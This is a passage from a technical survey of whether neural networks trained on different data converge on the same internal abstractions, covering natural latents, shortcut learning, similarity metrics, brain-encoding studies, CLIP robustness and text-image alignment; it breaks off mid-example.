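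Even when models are trained on a single distribution, computing the same function doesn't guarantee that they share a representation. Wentworth and Lorell start from the problem, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions with radically different internal structures. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) constructs a mathematical model in which networks can align perfectly, but most of the solutions with the lowest possible training error are not aligned, so something other than fit to the data must select the aligned ones.

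### What natural latents guarantee

Natural latents are an attempt to find internal variables that any good model of the same data must contain in some form. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each agent explains what she or he sees with a latent, an unobserved variable such as the temperature of a gas. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

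- *Mediation*: *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions approximately. Measuring any moderately large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk provides almost no information about a distant one. The bias of a die is also a natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500.

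If a fact can be read off *X*₁ alone and also off *X*₂ alone, then *X*₁ and *X*₂ share it, so any variable that explains everything they share must contain it. This gives the main theorem, that a redundant latent is a function of every mediating one. If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further constraints, only natural latents carry this guarantee. Both results are robust to small errors.

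If *X*₁ is the animal in a photograph and *X*₂ is the ground, the guarantee does not cover a pair of agents trained on the skewed and balanced collections, because it assumes that they agree on the probabilities. The natural latents also change. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the two-valued variable "cow on grass or camel on sand" would be an exact natural latent, because the animal or the ground alone would determine it and the two would have no other connection. With 90 per cent of the animals on their usual ground, knowing the ground still leaves 0.47 of the original one bit of uncertainty about the animal, so the variable is only a rough natural latent. The corresponding uncertainty in Wentworth and Lorell's worked example with a biased coin is 0.058 bits. In the balanced photographs, the ground gives no information about the animal, so the variable is not even a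 rough natural latent.

The result is much better for universality if each animal is cut out of its background, with *X*₁ as its front half and *X*₂ as its hind half. The backgrounds then no longer matter, because Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other observables. Cow heads go with cow tails in both collections, and if the animals otherwise look alike, both agents can agree on the probabilities. Since either half reveals the species, any latent that explains how the halves go together must contain the species. The theorem then guarantees that the species is recoverable from both agents' models, even though their photographs differ.

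But the guarantee covers only agents whose latents explain how the halves go together. A generative model has to learn this to produce whole animals, but a classifier with two labels does not, and one that kept only the colour of the ground would fall outside the theorem. Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some fact can be read from each part alone and the parts are independent once that fact is known. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited internal bandwidth to represent natural latents where they exist, but this is an intuition they have not proved.

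### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, study which of several useful features a network uses. A feature's *predictivity* is the probability that it alone gives the right label. Its *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They set out to vary the two independently.

Each of their artificial examples contained two hidden numbers whose signs predicted the class. The core number's sign was right 90 per cent of the time, and the shortcut number's sign was right no more often than that. They multiplied each number by a chosen scale, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two resulting vectors to form the input. A larger scale made a number more available without making it more informative. They then compared how much each trained network relied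 on the shortcut with how much a statistically optimal classifier did.

When both numbers were equally predictive, networks preferred the one with the larger scale. If the shortcut's scale was large enough relative to the core number's, they preferred the shortcut even though it was less predictive. In an experiment where the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core number, deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. Linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs, showed relatively little bias.

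Hermann and colleagues also prove a version of this result for very wide two-layer networks, using several approximations. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features at any scale. In a network of ReLUs (units that pass on positive values and block negative ones), the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂²,

where *a* is a feature's availability and *μ* rises with its predictivity. The network therefore leans on whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*. A predictivity of 90 per cent corresponds to a *μ* of 1.28, and 85 per cent corresponds to 1.04. According to this formula, the 85 per cent feature wins as soon as it is about 1.24 times as available as the other.

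In pictures, a feature's size can affect its availability. Hermann and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on pictures in which the colour of a square was the core feature and the colour of a circle was the shortcut. The classifier favoured the shortcut if the circle was large enough, even when the circle's colour was less predictive. They also trained classifiers on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background can match or contradict the type of bird. They kept the bird 99 per cent predictive. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on the contradictory pictures fell far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, raised accuracy again.

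Training data therefore affect the choice of feature through both how often grass appears with cows and how much of each picture is grass. If a photographer zoomed in on the cows, each picture would contain less grass, but grass would appear with cows just as often. The PMI table above would stay the same, but the classifier might learn a different feature.

This complicates one of the reasons Huh and colleagues give for convergence. They propose that networks are biased towards simple fits, and that this bias is stronger in larger networks, which should therefore have fewer possible solutions. But the easiest feature to extract can be the background, so networks that share this bias may converge on features of the grass as readily as on features of the cow.

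Hermann and colleagues measured which features drove a network's decisions. Their results show that the features a network relies on depend on its training data. They are weaker evidence that the features it represents also depend on the data, because a network may encode a feature that it hardly uses.

### The argument from data sensitivity

The case against strong universality combines these results:

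1. Strong universality covers every pair of training distributions that contain the same things.
2. For some of these pairs, networks learn different abstractions, because features differ in how often they occur together or in how available they are.
3. So strong universality is false.
4. Networks with similar training distributions may still learn the same abstractions, so conditional universality survives.

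Strong universality is a claim about all pairs of distributions, so a single counterexample refutes it. Most of the dispute is therefore about the second step. The PMI result supports that step for the geometry of contrastive learners, and the Waterbirds experiments support it for the features that classifiers use. Neither directly shows two networks with different sets of concepts. Showing that would require experiments in which researchers change the training data and then look for the concepts in the networks.

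The argument also does not establish how much networks will differ. PMI changes smoothly with the frequencies. For example, if the share of cows on grass falls from 90 to 85 per cent, PMI(cow, grass) falls only from 0.59 to 0.53. Someone who rejected strong universality could still hold that most abstractions barely change under most realistic changes of data. This weaker claim would be enough for many practical purposes, but not for an auditor worried about one particular shortcut.

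### "The hypothesis was always conditional"

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can accept this argument and still deny that it counts against the hypothesis. The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural*, though critical of the hypothesis, describes this reply. Suppose two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. If only the first develops an abstraction for "blue", hardly anyone would count this against the hypothesis, because the second system never received the colour information. The post concludes that the hypothesis must concern systems that receive the same or similar data.

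The post then argues that similar data is only one of many conditions for agents to learn the same abstractions. It describes a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. One agent scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the middle black and the rim white. The author expects the first agent to learn the abstractions "top half" and "bottom half" and the second to learn "middle" and "rim", even if they see the same grid and have the same limited memory. If similar goals, sensors, environments and constraints are all required, the hypothesis approaches the trivial claim that identical systems learn identical abstractions.

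A defender who replied under the post accepts only some of these conditions. On this view, the systems must share most of their environment. Their goals and constraints can differ, as long as these reward fairly general capabilities and the systems achieve them. Failure to converge under different goals would count against the hypothesis. Different sensors are an intermediate case, because systems with very different sensors should still converge if they become capable enough. For example, humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful abstractions as human capabilities grew.

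It is unclear whether a skewed collection of photographs counts as part of a network's environment or is more like a sensor pointed at a shared world. If it is part of the environment, the defender of universality has accepted conditional universality. If it is more like a sensor, strong enough networks should overcome the skew. The analogy with infrared is weak here, because people discovered infrared by building instruments and running experiments, whereas a network with a fixed dataset cannot collect the photographs it lacks, such as ones of cows on beaches.

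The camera example also makes the reply look easier than it is. A black-and-white camera removes information about colour, but the skewed photographs contain everything in the balanced ones, including cows on sand, in different proportions. The reply that the hypothesis was never about missing information does not explain why networks would disagree when nothing is missing. Huh and colleagues also explicitly claim convergence across different data, provided the data are a sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements.

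### "Pooling all the data restores convergence"

Narrow datasets may lead to idiosyncratic abstractions, but models increasingly learn from huge collections that cover nearly everything. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so adding tasks and data should shrink the set of representations that work. They suggest that with enough data, such as the whole internet and all offline scientific measurements, this set would become very small.

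*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports part of this with a theorem. Under certain conditions, a classifier that performs many tasks optimally must represent the underlying factors of its data separately. The paper concludes that diverse and comprehensive tasks drive convergence. The engineer's classifier shows why this might work. If it also had to name the ground, and had to get every photograph right, it could no longer merge cow with grass. Even the skewed collection would then force it to distinguish all four combinations, because the collection includes cows on sand. More tasks can therefore partly compensate for skewed frequencies, as long as training gives enough weight to the rare cases.

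Pooling photographs without adding tasks achieves less. If the engineer mixes the skewed and balanced collections in equal parts, cow and grass occur together with probability 0.35, and their PMI is ln 1.4, or 0.34. If she uses nine skewed photographs for every balanced one, their PMI is 0.54. Two laboratories could therefore pool the same sources in different proportions and train networks that approach different geometries. Networks trained on the same pool should agree, but conditional universality already predicts that.

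A larger dataset does not remove the skew either. Huh and colleagues argue that as a dataset grows, a model that does well on it also does better on reality. That holds if the dataset is a sample of reality. If people prefer to photograph cows in meadows, a billion of their photographs will give a very precise estimate of how often they photograph cows there, but will still overstate how often cows are in meadows. Huh and colleagues seem to accept something similar about social bias, since they expect larger models to amplify the biases in their data less but reflect them more accurately.

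Pooling may still work in practice. If most leading models are trained on largely overlapping data, their training distributions are similar, and conditional universality may be enough. The models' agreement would then depend on that overlap, so it would be weak evidence about a model trained on something else, such as medical scans or another model's outputs. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* notes that models described as having different training data were often trained on related or paired data.

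### "The world constrains every dataset"

The most serious objection to the argument from data sensitivity is that all datasets come from one world with the same physics. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) observes that most recent methods for comparing representations and extracting concepts implicitly assume that learning inverts a shared generative process, recovering the causes of the data. If it does, models trained on different datasets should recover the same causes.

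For photographs, however, the generative process includes the photographer. A network that inverted this process perfectly would recover the cow, the grass and the photographer's habit of photographing cows on grass. It would have to separate the photographer's contribution from the world's. The skewed photographs alone may not contain enough information to do so, since the same 90 per cent could result from cows avoiding sand or from photographers avoiding it.

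The objection is much stronger for some correlations than for others. A cow's head and hindquarters are parts of one body, so they go together in every collection of undoctored photographs. How often cows appear on grass varies with farming, climate and where the photographs were taken. We should therefore expect an abstraction to survive a change of data if the correlations that support it hold in both datasets, and to be at risk if they hold in only one. This criterion makes conditional universality more precise, because we can use it to identify which differences between datasets matter without first looking at what the networks learned. The criterion is not sufficient, since a network may still rely on an unstable feature that is easy to extract and neglect a stable one that is hard to extract.

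*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* draws a related distinction between natural abstractions, which belong to the structure of the world, and merely convergent ones, which appear because learners have similar data and are under similar pressures. The post notes that learners share their environment to different degrees. All face the same physics, fewer operate at the human scale of metres, seconds and kilograms, fewer still have similar sensors, and only some learn from human language. The author expects aliens to discover arithmetic and solid objects, but to share concepts such as chairs, money and promises mainly if they studied Earth or learned from human data. The author considers natural latents one important source of convergence, but thinks they do not determine which abstractions a particular learner will use.

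One commenter complains that the post never makes clear how natural and convergent abstractions differ. Similar systems should agree on both kinds, so their agreement doesn't show which kind an abstraction is. Changing the training distribution can at least partly distinguish them, because a natural abstraction reflects the world and should survive when accidental correlations in the data change.

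The post's author cares about the distinction because it bears on the concept of goodness. Some people take the behaviour of Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic language model, as a sign that training finds a general and perhaps natural abstraction of good. If the abstraction is only convergent, the model's concept and the human one could agree on nearly every ordinary case and still differ under strong optimisation. The author does not know whether the abstraction is natural or only convergent, and ordinary cases can't settle the question.

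## Experiments that change the training data

An abstraction that reflects the world should still appear when the training dataset changes. The direct way to test this is to train the same kind of network on two datasets and compare the results. Few researchers do this, because training is expensive and pretrained networks are often free. But pretrained networks usually differ in data, objective and architecture at once, so comparisons that vary only one of these are scarce.

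### Training data and comparison data

Each of these experiments involves two datasets. The *training data* determine what the networks learn. Researchers then feed the *comparison data* to the trained networks to compute a similarity score, which therefore depends on both datasets.

The measured similarity of two networks can depend heavily on the photographs used to compare them. The one-neuron networks for grass and cows had a CKA of 0.81 on the engineer's photographs and about zero on balanced ones. If the two networks had been trained on different collections, the first score would suggest that the difference in training data hardly mattered, and the second that it mattered a great deal.

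Ciernik and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters for real networks in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They used 64 vision models and 23 datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to satellite and medical images. For each dataset, they computed the CKA of every pair of models (2,016 pairs), then correlated these scores between datasets. The correlation averaged 0.756, so models that are relatively alike on one dataset tend to be relatively alike on another, but about 43 per cent of the variation remains unexplained.

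A correlation also ignores any overall rise or fall in the scores. If three pairs of models score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on one dataset and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on another, the correlation is 1 even though every similarity has halved. The scores did change between datasets. One group of models, most of them supervised (trained on pictures with labels), looked very similar to each other on photographs of pets and much less so on ImageNet. Photographs of aircraft and some medical images gave scores unlike those from almost every other dataset.

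Ciernik and colleagues found that the training objective best explained which similarities between models carried over from one dataset to another, while architecture and size mattered less. Besides supervised models, they studied image-text models, which learn to match pictures with captions, and self-supervised models, which learn from pictures alone, for example by recognising two altered copies of one picture as the same. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent across datasets, and similarities between image-text and supervised models were the least consistent.

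The effect of the objective is hard to separate from that of the training data here. Sixteen of the 20 self-supervised models had learned from ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-category version of ImageNet. None of the 14 image-text models had learned from ImageNet, and 12 of them had learned from one of four captioned collections. Ciernik and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with architecture and size fixed, but this does not distinguish the effect of learning from captions from that of the captioned pictures. Shared data cannot fully explain the pattern, because many of the supervised models had also learned from ImageNet and their similarities were less consistent.

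Ciernik and colleagues also checked whether accurate models have similar representations, as Huh and colleagues expect. On datasets of one kind of thing, such as flowers or pets, the models nearly always did. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain more contextual cues, including backgrounds, which give models more ways to get the right answer. We would expect this result if some models relied on the grass around a cow and others on the cow itself, but the researchers did not test which features the models used.

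### Swapping one collection of photographs for another

Ciernik and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the training data. They used four architectures, each with versions trained on ImageNet, which is labelled by object, and on Places365, which is labelled by scene. The similarities among the Places365 networks were more consistent across comparison datasets than those among the ImageNet networks. The researchers suggest that a narrower training set allows fewer solutions, so networks may converge on a specialised representation instead of a general one.

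This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation within a collection rests on only six points, because four networks make six pairs. To address the dispute about universality, we would also want to know whether an ImageNet network resembles a Places365 network less than it resembles another ImageNet network, which is a somewhat different question from consistency. In supervised learning, a new collection also brings new labels, so these networks differed in their task as well as their images.

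A better-known paper, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), compares networks with people on an odd-one-out task, using 1.46 million human answers. Participants saw three pictures at a time, drawn from 1,854 kinds of object, and chose the one least like the others. For a network, the paper pairs the two pictures with the most similar representations and counts the third as the network's answer. Guessing gives 33 per cent agreement with people, and no method can exceed about 67 per cent because people disagree with each other.

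When ResNet-50, a widely used image network, was trained on the same ImageNet pictures with different objectives, its agreement with people varied substantially. Among self-supervised networks, contrastive learners agreed with people better than networks trained with positive pairs alone, even though the positive-pair networks did better on ImageNet. Different architectures trained with the same objective agreed with people about equally well. The number of parameters made no visible difference, and ImageNet accuracy was almost unrelated to agreement with people (correlation 0.10).

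The most controlled evidence on training data comes from three models trained on EcoSet, another large collection of natural images. Its makers intended it to produce networks that match human perception better than ImageNet networks do. However, compared with ImageNet models of the same architecture, the EcoSet models gained less from a linear transformation fitted to human answers, and overall they agreed with people less. The choice of photographs therefore affected the geometry.

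Models trained on larger and more varied collections showed better agreement. After the linear transformation, image-text models and one very large classifier reached 60 to 61.5 per cent. The classifier had learned from JFT-3B, a proprietary set of labelled pictures, so the improvement does not require captions. The number of pictures does not seem to explain it, since image-text collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures gave similar results. But these models differ from the ImageNet models in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which property of the data helped.

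The benefit also depended on the concept. On sports-related objects, image-text models and the JFT-3B classifier did much better than all the others. On vehicles, some ResNets did best before the transformation, and image-text models were among the worst.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also supply evidence for universality. They used a model derived from the human answers, with 45 dimensions such as how animal-like or vehicle-like an object is, which predicts people's choices almost as well as possible. They then tried to predict each dimension from each network's representations with a linear regression. For most networks, whatever their training data, the regression explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in the dimensions that matter most to people, but it did worse on the less important ones. This supports the reply to the PMI argument, which is that networks may share concepts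 even when their geometry differs. The networks seem to contain the main human concepts but to give them different weights.

### Photographs, satellite images and cells

Many researchers compare networks with brain activity instead of human judgments. They record brain activity while people look at pictures, run the same pictures through a network, and fit a linear map from the network's activations to the recordings. The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on pictures not used to fit the map.

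*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 models in this way, grouped so that the models in each comparison differed mainly in one respect. According to the preprint, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, the training images had the largest and most consistent effect. Neither architecture nor objective made much difference when other factors were held constant. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, did about as well as transformers, which let every patch of a picture influence every other. Purely visual contrastive learners did about as well as image-text models.

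Conwell and colleagues found that many models predicted brain activity about equally well despite clear differences in their representations, so the usual methods may be too flexible. The linear map behind an encoding score can pick out whatever in a network resembles the brain and ignore the rest. This limits what encoding scores can tell us about universality, because two architectures can score equally without learning the same thing.

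Two comparisons with matched architectures also found that the training images affect how well a network predicts brain responses. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet or Places365 predicted responses in brain regions selective for faces, bodies and places better than one trained only on faces. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, two architectures predicted the activity of neurons best after training on ImageNet's million or so images. Larger datasets gave worse predictions, whether they contained 1.8 million photographs of places, 400 million captioned pictures or 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The datasets in that experiment differed in size by a factor of up to about 3,500, and training on the captioned pictures used a different objective,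 so we can't attribute the differences to the content of the pictures alone.

Hosseini and colleagues found a similar result for text. Language models trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity about as well as models trained on billions, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 brain-imaging studies.

The most carefully controlled experiment comes from Meta. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, from scratch. Three had the same 300-million-parameter architecture and the same settings, and each learned from 10 million images. One learned from ordinary photographs (web pictures, including Instagram posts and street views), one from satellite images and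 one from microscope images of cells. DINOv3 needs no labels, so all three had the same training task, unlike the ImageNet and Places365 networks, whose task changed with their images.

Training on each of the three kinds of image improved the encoding score. A network trained only on pictures of cells predicted human brain responses to everyday scenes better than the same network with random weights. Raugel and colleagues infer that the networks learn some visual features common to all these images. This result is some of the better evidence for universality, because the three training sets share no subject matter and so overlapping data cannot explain it.

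The network trained on photographs still did significantly better than the others (p < 0.001). It also did best on two other scores, which measure whether a network's layers follow the order in which signals spread through the brain's regions and the order in which responses arise over time. Its advantage extended from the primary visual cortex, which handles edges and other simple patterns, to part of the prefrontal cortex. This fits poorly with the idea that all networks learn the same simple features and differ only in complex ones. Raugel and colleagues describe the convergence of the other two networks as partial and locate it in early visual areas, but the network trained on photographs did better even there.

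The experiment held a lot fixed, but the networks differed in how closely their training images resembled the test images. The people in the scanner looked at natural scenes and everyday objects, so the network trained on photographs was tested on images like those in its training data, while the others were tested on images unlike any in theirs. Even if the network trained on cell images had learned excellent features for membranes and nuclei, those features would not have improved its match to the brain, because no participant looked at a cell. The result shows that networks trained on photographs represent photographs more as brains do than the other networks do. We can't infer from it how much the three networks' representations differ from one another, because Raugel and colleagues compared each network only with the brain.

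Network size had a consistent but small effect. With ordinary photographs and the same training length, the encoding score averaged over the recorded brain area rose from 0.096 at 21 million parameters to 0.107 at 1.1 billion. Training had a larger effect, raising the score of the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, from 0.03 to 0.09.

### Robustness depends on the pictures

A network's accuracy on changed test pictures can reveal, at least indirectly, which features it relies on, because a network that relies on a shortcut loses accuracy when the shortcut fails. Similarity scores cannot easily reveal these features. CLIP, a family of image-text models from OpenAI, became known for losing little accuracy on changed test pictures. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP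 loses about 6.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, set out to find the cause. CLIP differed from earlier networks in the number of its training pictures, their distribution, its use of captions in training and in testing, and its contrastive objective. They compared networks by *effective robustness*, which is

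*ρ*(*f*) = acc_shifted(*f*) − *β*(acc_ordinary(*f*)),

where *β* gives the accuracy on the changed test that we would expect of an ImageNet network with the same ordinary accuracy. If ImageNet networks that score 75 per cent on the ordinary test typically score 63 per cent on the new one, a network that scores 75 and 69 has an effective robustness of 6 points. The measure prevents a network from seeming robust just because it is more accurate overall.

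To isolate the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one ResNet-50 to match the pictures with this text and another to sort them into classes. On most of the changed tests, both models showed the same relationship between accuracy on the standard ImageNet test and accuracy on the changed one, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained language network raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy on the changed tests beyond what standard accuracy predicts.

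Fang and colleagues then did the reverse, removing most of the language from a collection that does produce robustness, the nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures of YFCC-15M. A CLIP model trained on this collection scored 37.9 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 per cent on the changed tests. They compared it with a network of the same architecture that first learned from the pictures alone and was then trained as a classifier on the 11 per cent whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7 and 18.8 per cent, with similar effective robustness. Contrastive training on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness. Earlier research had found that training on a random subset of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against the number of pictures being the cause.

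Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness, and they attribute this to its diversity. They have good evidence that the distribution matters, because the robustness persisted when the training objective changed and disappeared when the training pictures came from ImageNet. The evidence that diversity is the reason is weaker, because YFCC and ImageNet differ in many ways and the experiments changed the whole collection instead of varying its diversity alone. The networks were also much less accurate than OpenAI's. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that the experiments covered only a low range of accuracy, and treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as unresolved.

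### A shared core

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) makes the broadest claim for universality in vision. It examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or directions in activation space, from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. It found that the networks share a set of dimensions for representing natural images, and that these shared dimensions are the ones most similar to the brain's. Keeping only a network's most universal dimensions, fewer than ten of them, had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

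This is compatible with the effects of data described above, because the findings mostly concern different parts of a representation. A layer can have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If networks share ten that account for most of their resemblance to the brain, they can still differ in all the others. The regressions of Muttenthaler and colleagues fit this explanation, since they recovered the concepts most important to people from nearly every network and the minor ones less reliably.

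Chen and Bonner's result is also limited to comparisons on natural images, where cows and grass tend to appear together. A direction that separates farm scenes from deserts could therefore be universal without representing the concept of cow or of grass. In any case, a shared core offers an auditor only limited reassurance, because the feature that makes a classifier fail to recognize a cow on a beach may contribute little to its overall similarity with other networks, and may well lie outside the ten shared directions.

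### When architecture seems to matter more

*Nature vs. Nurture*, an ICLR 2026 paper, finds that architecture does matter. It tests whether one image model's representations can be translated into another's, using linear encoders and decoders that pass every model's representations through one shared space. It then measures how well the translations work for tasks such as classification and retrieval. Compatibility was limited, and the quality of translation between pairs of models formed a pattern like a family tree, which reflected both architecture and training. This is a stricter test than an encoding score, because the translation has to preserve enough of a representation to be useful. But "training" covers both the data and the objective, so we can't tell from the pattern how much of the distance between two families comes from their training images.

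In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) argues that architecture may predict the similarity between language models better than the source of their data does. He compared four models: Qwen2-0.5B (Alibaba), Phi-3-mini (Microsoft), Mistral-7B (Mistral AI) and FLAN-T5-base (Google). The first three are causal, meaning that each word's representation depends only on that word and the words before it. FLAN-T5's encoder also uses the words that follow. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 between causal models and at most 0.11 between a causal model and FLAN-T5.

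Mutual kNN did not confirm the difference. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.43 among the causal models and from 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5, so the ranges largely overlap. CKA also failed a basic check. Cárdenas Piepereit repeated the comparison of Qwen2 with FLAN-T5 using copies with random weights, which should have less in common than the trained models:

| Score, middle layers | Random weights | Trained |
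|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |

He attributes the reversal to a few very large activations in the trained models, which dominate CKA and Procrustes. The small number of inputs probably contributed too, since the word comparison used only 24 pairs of words, or at most 48 inputs. For white noise in layers 768 neurons wide, the chance formula *d*/(*n* + *d*) gives 0.94, so untrained networks can be expected to score high. If one direction dominates each trained network, its effective dimension is close to 1 and the chance level falls to about 0.02. The trained score of 0.013 to 0.015 is then about what chance would produce. Without calibration, a CKA of 0.01 and a CKA of 0.8 could both mean that two networks have nothing in common.

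Another experiment supports the architectural claim somewhat better. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to convert one model's activations for a question into another model's, and checked whether the result was closest to the right question out of 20. For the three pairs of causal models he tried, it was closest to the right question in 45 to 50 per cent of cases. For conversion from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the figure was 5 per cent, which is the chance rate. However, inserting the converted activations into a model while it generated text had a detectable effect for only one of the three causal pairs, so even a good match between representations did not guarantee that one model could use another's.

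These results cannot separate the effect of architecture from the effects of training objective and instruction training, because FLAN-T5, the only non-causal model, also differed in both. Different developers may also have used much of the same web text, which could partly explain why the causal models resemble one another. In three of the four models, words from the same topic tended to cluster more reliably than synonyms. Cárdenas Piepereit takes this as a sign of co-occurrence in the training text. The PMI argument predicts this kind of dependence on data.

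### How much weight each factor carries

In most of the controlled comparisons in vision, changing the architecture had the smallest effect. Whether the data or the objective matters more depends on the outcome being measured. When the training pictures were fixed to ImageNet, changing the objective substantially altered agreement with human judgments but left effective robustness almost unchanged. Changing the pictures affected both. The objective may therefore matter as much as the data for how a network arranges concepts, but the data seem to matter most for whether it fails when a familiar cue disappears.

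Any ranking of these factors also depends on how far researchers varied each one. Photographs differ from images of cells far more than ImageNet differs from EcoSet, and a causal language model may differ from a bidirectional one more than two image classifiers differ from each other. There is no reason to expect the factors to have the same relative importance in all of these cases. For language models, the evidence is too thin and too confounded to support any ranking.

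These experiments establish that training data matter, but they do not quite refute the charitable form of strong universality, which covers only things that both datasets contain. Places365 and ImageNet depict different things in different proportions, and satellite images contain no recognisable cows. Hermann and colleagues did vary frequencies alone in their Waterbirds experiments, but they measured which features a classifier relied on, not which ones it had learned. A defender of strong universality can still reply that the networks in the other experiments differed because their datasets contained different things. To answer that reply, researchers would have to train matched networks on skewed and balanced versions of one collection and compare them on balanced pictures, where the presence of a cow does not predict the presence of grass.

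## Whether models of text, images and sound converge

A language model learns from text and a vision model from grids of pixels, so if they represent the world in the same way, the form of their data cannot be the reason. The content could be, since people write about many of the things they photograph. Huh and colleagues' own evidence for convergence across modalities comes largely from one experiment with 1,024 captioned pictures. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), who disagree with them, repeated that experiment with up to 15 million captioned pictures in *Back into Plato's Cave*.

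### The experiment with Wikipedia captions

Huh and colleagues gave the 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models, then compared the neighbours using mutual kNN with *k* = 10. Each word of a caption has its own activations, so they averaged these into one vector. They found no strong agreement when they used only the last word's activations. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score.

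Huh and colleagues ranked the language models by how well each one predicts web text. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was nearly linear. Better vision models likewise agreed more with language models. CLIP scored higher than the models trained without captions, but its score dropped after further training on ImageNet categories. The highest score was only 0.16, where chance gives 0.01 and perfect agreement gives 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

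They chose mutual kNN partly because they doubted that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, matters much. When they varied the number of neighbours, the trend was clearest with few. This is limited evidence that the models agree about fine detail, because an item's nearest neighbours can be only as similar to it as the gallery allows. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 make up about 1 per cent of the gallery. If it contains only eight photographs of cars, the ten nearest neighbours of a red sports car must include things that are not cars.

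### A gallery of 15 million

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pictures as queries and searched for their neighbours in two larger galleries, one with a million captioned pictures from Wikipedia and one with 15 million from the web collection LAION-400M. They first removed duplicates, which would have counted as easy matches. As expected, the nearest neighbours were closer in larger galleries. In the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour (1 means their vectors point the same way) rose from 0.80 among 1,024 pictures to 0.91 among a million. For captions in the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

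But the two models usually found different neighbours. Mutual kNN with *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 in the small gallery to 0.008 among 15 million pictures, and with *k* = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Models of the same modality did not diverge like this. With *k* = 1 and galleries of up to a million, two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP's vision model, which had very different training, agreed less, but their score still held up far better than the scores between text and images. Mutual kNN is harder to satisfy in a large gallery, but these comparisons show that this does not fully explain the fall between text and images.

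Agreement between text and images stayed stable as the gallery grew if *k* was kept at 1 per cent of the gallery's size. In the gallery of a million pictures, the trend in agreement with language-model quality disappeared when *k* was 10 and returned when *k* was 1 per cent of the gallery.

Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern when they chose the best layers again for each gallery, used larger versions of both models, or switched to models from other families. They also used Gemini, a Google model, to write new captions for the million Wikipedia pictures, averaging 478 words. The new captions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew.

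### Why agreement can fall and stay the same

Suppose a gallery contains captioned photographs of 100 animal species, with the same number of each. A vision model and a language model both place animals of the same species closer together than animals of different species. Within a species, the vision model arranges the animals by pose, while the language model arranges them by the age given in the caption, which is unrelated to pose.

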